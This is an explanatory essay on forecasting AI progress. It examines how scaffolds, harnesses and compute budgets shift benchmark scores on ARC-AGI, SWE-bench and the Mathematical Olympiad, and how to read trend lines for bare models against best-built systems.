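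Some forecasters are giving up on the word AGI. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who talk about timelines mean different things, and that careful ones name a milestone, such as AI that can fully automate AI research or AI that can do every digital task. Naming a milestone makes the task much clearer, but it doesn't settle what counts as a single system, because a laboratory might automate its research with one model, a team of agents or a hundred specialised tools.

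### A clearer question

A forecasting question can specify in advance what counts as part of the system, then choose tasks that a mere collection of parts would fail, without settling what "one AI" really means. New tasks test whether the system can do more than its builders planned for, and tasks that need two abilities at once test whether its parts work together. A system that passes both kinds of task deserves to be called general, whatever is inside it. A forecaster who cares only about single networks can limit the system to one set of weights.

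The numbers in this version are only examples:

> Will an AI system pass the following test before January 1, 2030? The entrant submits one package of model weights, code, prompts and tools, which may contain any number of models. Nobody may alter the package after that, but it may learn during the test. The same package attempts all 200 tasks and receives each one in ordinary words, pictures or sound, with no label to show which part should handle it. An outside panel publishes 100 of the tasks a year in advance and writes the other 100 after the package is submitted. Fifty of the new tasks require two abilities at the same time, such as changing tactics in a video game in response to spoken advice. The package has eight hours and $1,000 for each task, and it may use the internet but not human help. Within those limits it may make any number of attempts before it submits its one answer.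 To pass, it must do at least as well as the median of 20 university graduates, who get the same time and internet access, on at least 90 of the published tasks, 90 of the new tasks and 45 of those that require two abilities. The panel also tests the package's main model without the other parts and publishes the result, which does not affect the outcome. Three judges, named in the question on the day it opens, inspect the package and settle disputes by majority vote; an announcement by the developer is not enough. The date of a pass is the day the successful test ends. If no package has passed by the deadline, the answer is no, even if people believe that an untested system could have passed.

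## How scores change when a model is tested with search, tools and extra code

The example question calls for two results, one for the whole package and one for its main model alone, and these can differ widely. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with one set of connecting code and 100% with another. Anyone extrapolating from past scores therefore has to know what was tested each time.

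### What an evaluator can test

Evaluators can test the bare model, put every model in the same standard scaffold, or accept the best scaffold anyone can build. (Many of them say "harness" instead of "scaffold".) They need to report the cost per task with any of these scores, because many scaffolds work by making more attempts, and each attempt costs money.

The idea of a bare model is clear only when a task consists of one question and one answer. To repair a program or play a game, a model needs a scaffold, and someone has to decide how much of the history the scaffold keeps. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety runs every model on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standard scaffold called Terminus-2. This scaffold offers a command line and no other special tools.

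Outsiders also can't confirm that a commercial model is running without added tools. They reach it through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests, and the company may run its own tools behind that interface, as the *ARC-AGI-3* report acknowledges.

Even the computer a test runs on affects the score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with the same Claude model and scaffold under six limits on memory and other resources. Success rates rose as the limits loosened, mainly because fewer runs failed for technical reasons.

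### One model in several scaffolds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on coding agents' scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in Python software, changing only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) built a common testing system to vary the model, the scaffold and the benchmark separately. They tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs.

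On CORE-Bench, one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, agents have to reproduce a scientific paper's results using its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly twice as accurate in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as in the leaderboard's standard scaffold for that benchmark.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that neither Opus 4.5 in Claude Code nor GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex did better than METR's own default scaffolds. It compared them by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. One of the default scaffolds, called ReAct, lets the model act, shows it the result and repeats. The other adds an adviser that the agent consults before every action.

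The two results are compatible because a scaffold's gain is always measured against another scaffold. CORE-Bench's standard scaffold seems to have held Opus 4.5 back, while METR's did not. The tasks also differed, so neither result shows how much Claude Code improves models in general.

Scaffolds with similar scores can also use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

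Standard scaffolds also become outdated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and that scores rose significantly. Epoch AI retested the most important models and now leaves the older results off its main graph. Adding the new scores to the old results would have made the upgrade look like a jump in the models' ability.

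### Counting a scaffold's gain as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such gains in a common unit. They reviewed published techniques of five kinds: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of selecting among solutions, and generating data for further training. For each technique, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

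A simple version of the calculation assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

```
compute-equivalent gain = 10^(points added by the technique / points added by ten times the compute)
```

Suppose that ten times the training compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score. A scaffold that adds 7 points then raises the score as much as about 5 times the compute would (10^0.7), and one that adds 13 points raises it as much as about 20 times the compute would. If developers increase their training compute fourfold every year, models without a scaffold would take about 14 months to match the first gain and about 26 months to match the second.

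Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 5 times, and some as much as increasing it more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. But they relied on other people's experiments rather than running their own, and each factor holds only for the benchmark used to estimate it. For instance, the factor for AlphaZero's gain of nearly 700 points from search would be different in Go.

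### ARC-AGI in 2024 and 2025

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test whether a program can work out something new, and the nonprofit foundation ARC Prize runs them. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task. GPT-4o by itself solved 5% of the tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

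In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt got a much higher score with the same model, GPT-4o. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes how he had it write about 8,000 Python programs for each task, then ran them on the example pairs to see which gave the right grids. He also had it reason step by step and revise some of its programs. This method solved 50% of a public set of tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 43% on a set that ARC Prize keeps off the internet, at a cost of $40,000.

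The method works because a rare success becomes a common one after enough attempts. If each program is right with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

```
chance that at least one of n programs is right = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If one program in 10,000 is right, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 8,000 attempts will include a right program 55% of the time. If one in 1,000 is right, 8,000 attempts will nearly always include one. Testing the programs on the example pairs then shows which to keep, although a wrong program occasionally passes too. Without this test, a right program would be hard to find among thousands of wrong ones.

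In the version on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt estimated that he spent about six days writing prompts, finding better ways to turn grids into text and testing on practice tasks. Some of the 38 extra points therefore came from his work rather than from GPT-4o.

Compute-equivalent gain is not a meaningful measure for the first version of ARC-AGI, because larger models barely improved the score. GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-4 scored close to zero. If a hundredfold increase in compute had added five points, another 38 points would have required about 10^15 times more compute. That figure means only that training bigger models of the same kind was the wrong way to improve this score, not that there had been fifteen orders of magnitude of progress.

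*Boosting Performance on ARC is a Matter of Perspective* (2025) lists results on the public evaluation tasks, with a somewhat lower figure for Greenblatt than his own. In order of date, they are:

| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's program search | June 2024 | 42% |
| o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model | September 2024 | 21% |
| Jeremy Berman's evolutionary program search | December 2024 | 58.5% |
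| o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model | December 2024 | 82.8% |

A forecaster waiting for a score of 40% would have recorded it in June if they counted any system, but not until December if they counted only models. Even the o3 result wasn't quite a score for the model alone, because it came from six attempts at each task.

The same thing happened with ARC-AGI-2, a harder version that takes people about five minutes a task. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 a task. The company Poetiq added a refinement loop that generates a solution, checks it, and uses the result to improve the next attempt. This raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 a task, about 38 times as much. Poetiq said the loop brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar score for about $60 a task. ARC Prize opened a separate leaderboard category for such systems.

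Bare models soon passed these scores. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize had expected general improvements of this kind to move "behind the API", as chain-of-thought prompting already had. That technique, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, began outside the model. OpenAI later trained its models to do it unprompted, so bare models now do some of what once required a scaffold.

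### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

ARC-AGI-3, which opened in March 2026, drops the player into an unfamiliar game with no instructions. Its score depends on how many actions the player takes:

```
score for a level = min(1.15, h / a)²
```

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took, and *h* is the number a fairly efficient human player needed. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Because the ratio is squared, a scaffold that saves actions can raise the score a lot even if the AI doesn't solve any more levels.

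At first the official leaderboard allowed no scaffold beyond a short prompt and a record of the model's own replies. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who had prepared it for the test. To show how much preparation could do, it released a program that gets a perfect score on the public games by replaying human moves.

ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game it scored 0% both ways. So the model could read the grids and play this kind of game if someone supplied the right strategy, but the strategy did not carry over to every game. Without a scaffold, Opus 4.6 had the top score on the first leaderboard, at 0.5%.

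OpenAI objected to the test conditions in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official code discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The code also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises old messages. The score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens.

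*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score with the same model. Their scaffold, Schema, has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| With retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
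| With Schema | 95.35% |

The last figure is a little inflated. Zeng and colleagues took the games on which the model had scored below 80, reran them with more reasoning, and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while they built Schema.

In his reply to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings that any customer can use, provided that the evaluator reports the settings and the cost. The article's headline comparison is unsound because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the hidden ones. ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the hidden ones in its original report, but describes them as harder in its current policy.

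Under that policy, ARC Prize may report two results for a model. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. Neither includes web search or code execution by default. Results from any other setup go on a community leaderboard, where builders report most of the scores themselves.

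ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* was the first announcement to give both scores. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter for about $19,000. That is roughly $475 and $340 for each of the 55 hidden games. Both runs exceeded the $10,000 limit that the testing policy still sets. The higher score cost less, unlike Poetiq's, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning needs to reason less and wastes fewer moves. More reasoning per move also lowered the cost with the Standard harness, from $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at maximum effort.

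The scores that Faisal reports from early December are the latest:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20 points. With the adapters, it leads by 2.5 points, and both models are close to the maximum score. The adapters seem fairer for comparing models with people, who also remember their reasoning between moves. The Standard harness is a narrower test, partly of how well a model chooses what to write down.

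The competition that ARC Prize runs alongside the leaderboard gives some evidence that scaffolds can transfer to new games after all, because its entries run on games that the entrants have never seen. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, though on a different set of games. It had also won a prize for the June stage, with an entry that ARC Prize (2026) describes as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python.

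### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems, worth 7 points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, estimated the chance that any kind of AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano said about 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

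In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised programs on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof searched for computer-checked proofs in Lean, using a method based on AlphaZero's, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. Together the programs solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold.

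At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the AI score depended on which programs were counted as one system. AlphaProof solved three problems and earned 21 points, enough for bronze but one point short of silver. AlphaGeometry 2 earned 7 points. The combined system, in which each problem went to one of the programs according to its subject, reached silver with 28 points.

A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. They worked in ordinary language, without tools, within the students' time limit. But they were not quite bare models. Google DeepMind's version explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, and its developers had given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. OpenAI's also used a lot of computation while it worked. Aristotle,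 a specialised system from the company Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five problems.

The 2024 result was strong evidence that an AI would soon win gold, since one more point would have been enough. It was weak evidence about general AI, because neither program could do anything outside mathematics, and AlphaProof's success with search depended on a computer checking every step, so it was little evidence of how well search would work on tasks without such a checker.

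The 2025 result settled the prediction, and it justified a larger change of mind about general models because the same kind of model also wrote code and answered ordinary questions, and it had produced long proofs without a program to check them. ARC Prize was more cautious at the time. It credited the medal to reasoning systems but thought they could reliably automate only fields where the model had enough knowledge and the answers could be checked.

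Mathematics remained such a field, and there the 2025 result was the better guide to what followed. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from general models, and so did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that, as Faisal notes, Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. A forecaster who dismissed the 2025 medal as another AlphaProof would not have expected general models to produce these proofs.

### Two trend lines

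Suppose the best bare model scores 20% on a benchmark today and gains 2.5 points a month, while the best system anyone has built scores 45% and gains 2 points a month. A forecaster wants to know when AI will reach 80%.

```
bare model:     20 + 2.5 × t = 80,   so t = 24 months
best system:    45 + 2 × t = 80,     so t = 17.5 months
```

| Month | Bare model | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 45% |
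| 6 | 35% | 57% |
| 12 | 50% | 69% |
| 17.5 | 64% | 80% |
| 24 | 80% | 93% |

Both dates are right, and they are more than six months apart. Mixing the two lines is the serious mistake. A forecaster who records the bare model's 35% in month 6 and the best system's 69% in month 12 will see a gain of almost 6 points a month and expect 80% by month 14, before either line reaches it. A forecaster who records the system's 57% in month 6 and the bare model's 50% in month 12 will see a fall, and may conclude that progress has stopped.

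Scores for the bare model and for the model with its scaffold seldom follow straight lines, and the two affect each other. When developers train a model to do what its scaffold used to do, the bare model's score jumps towards the scaffolded score. Engineers then build new scaffolds around the new model, if the benchmark still leaves room for higher scores.

### Which line to follow

The trend in scores for bare models, or for models in one fixed scaffold, better shows what training has achieved. It is also a better guide to performance on new tasks, because nobody has built scaffolds for those yet. On the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, the best result without special help rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 7.8% and then 30.2% in July, 62.7% in September and 81.2% in December. Changes to the scaffold cannot explain most of that rise.

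But the line isolates training less cleanly than it appears to, because a fixed scaffold suits some models better than others. Gemini 4 Argon loses 48 points when it moves from its adapter to the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30. Companies can also train for a benchmark once its format is public. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 came out. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning runs, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor and only tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

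The line for the best systems is more relevant in practice, because a business that wants its software fixed, or a criminal who wants to break into it, will use whatever scaffold works. A safety evaluator who tests only the bare model may therefore conclude that a dangerous ability is years away when somebody could spend a week building a scaffold that provides it, much as Greenblatt built one for GPT-4o.

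A best-system line has its own distortions. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test. By the end of July 2026, three systems on ARC Prize's community leaderboard had self-reported scores of 99% or more on the public games, at a cost of between $400 and about $3,000. The public games can therefore be solved at that cost, but the scores don't measure how the same systems would do on a game their builders had never seen. A best-system line is most informative when the tasks are hidden, as in the ARC Prize competition.

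Cost can also make the bare model worth using before the best system, even if the system reaches 80% first. In the example above, suppose that the system costs $30 a task when it reaches 80% in month 17.5, and that its price falls by two thirds every year. The bare model costs $1 a task when it reaches 80% in month 24. An employer who pays people $10 for the same task could save money by using the bare model from month 24, but the system's price would not fall to $10 until month 29.5.
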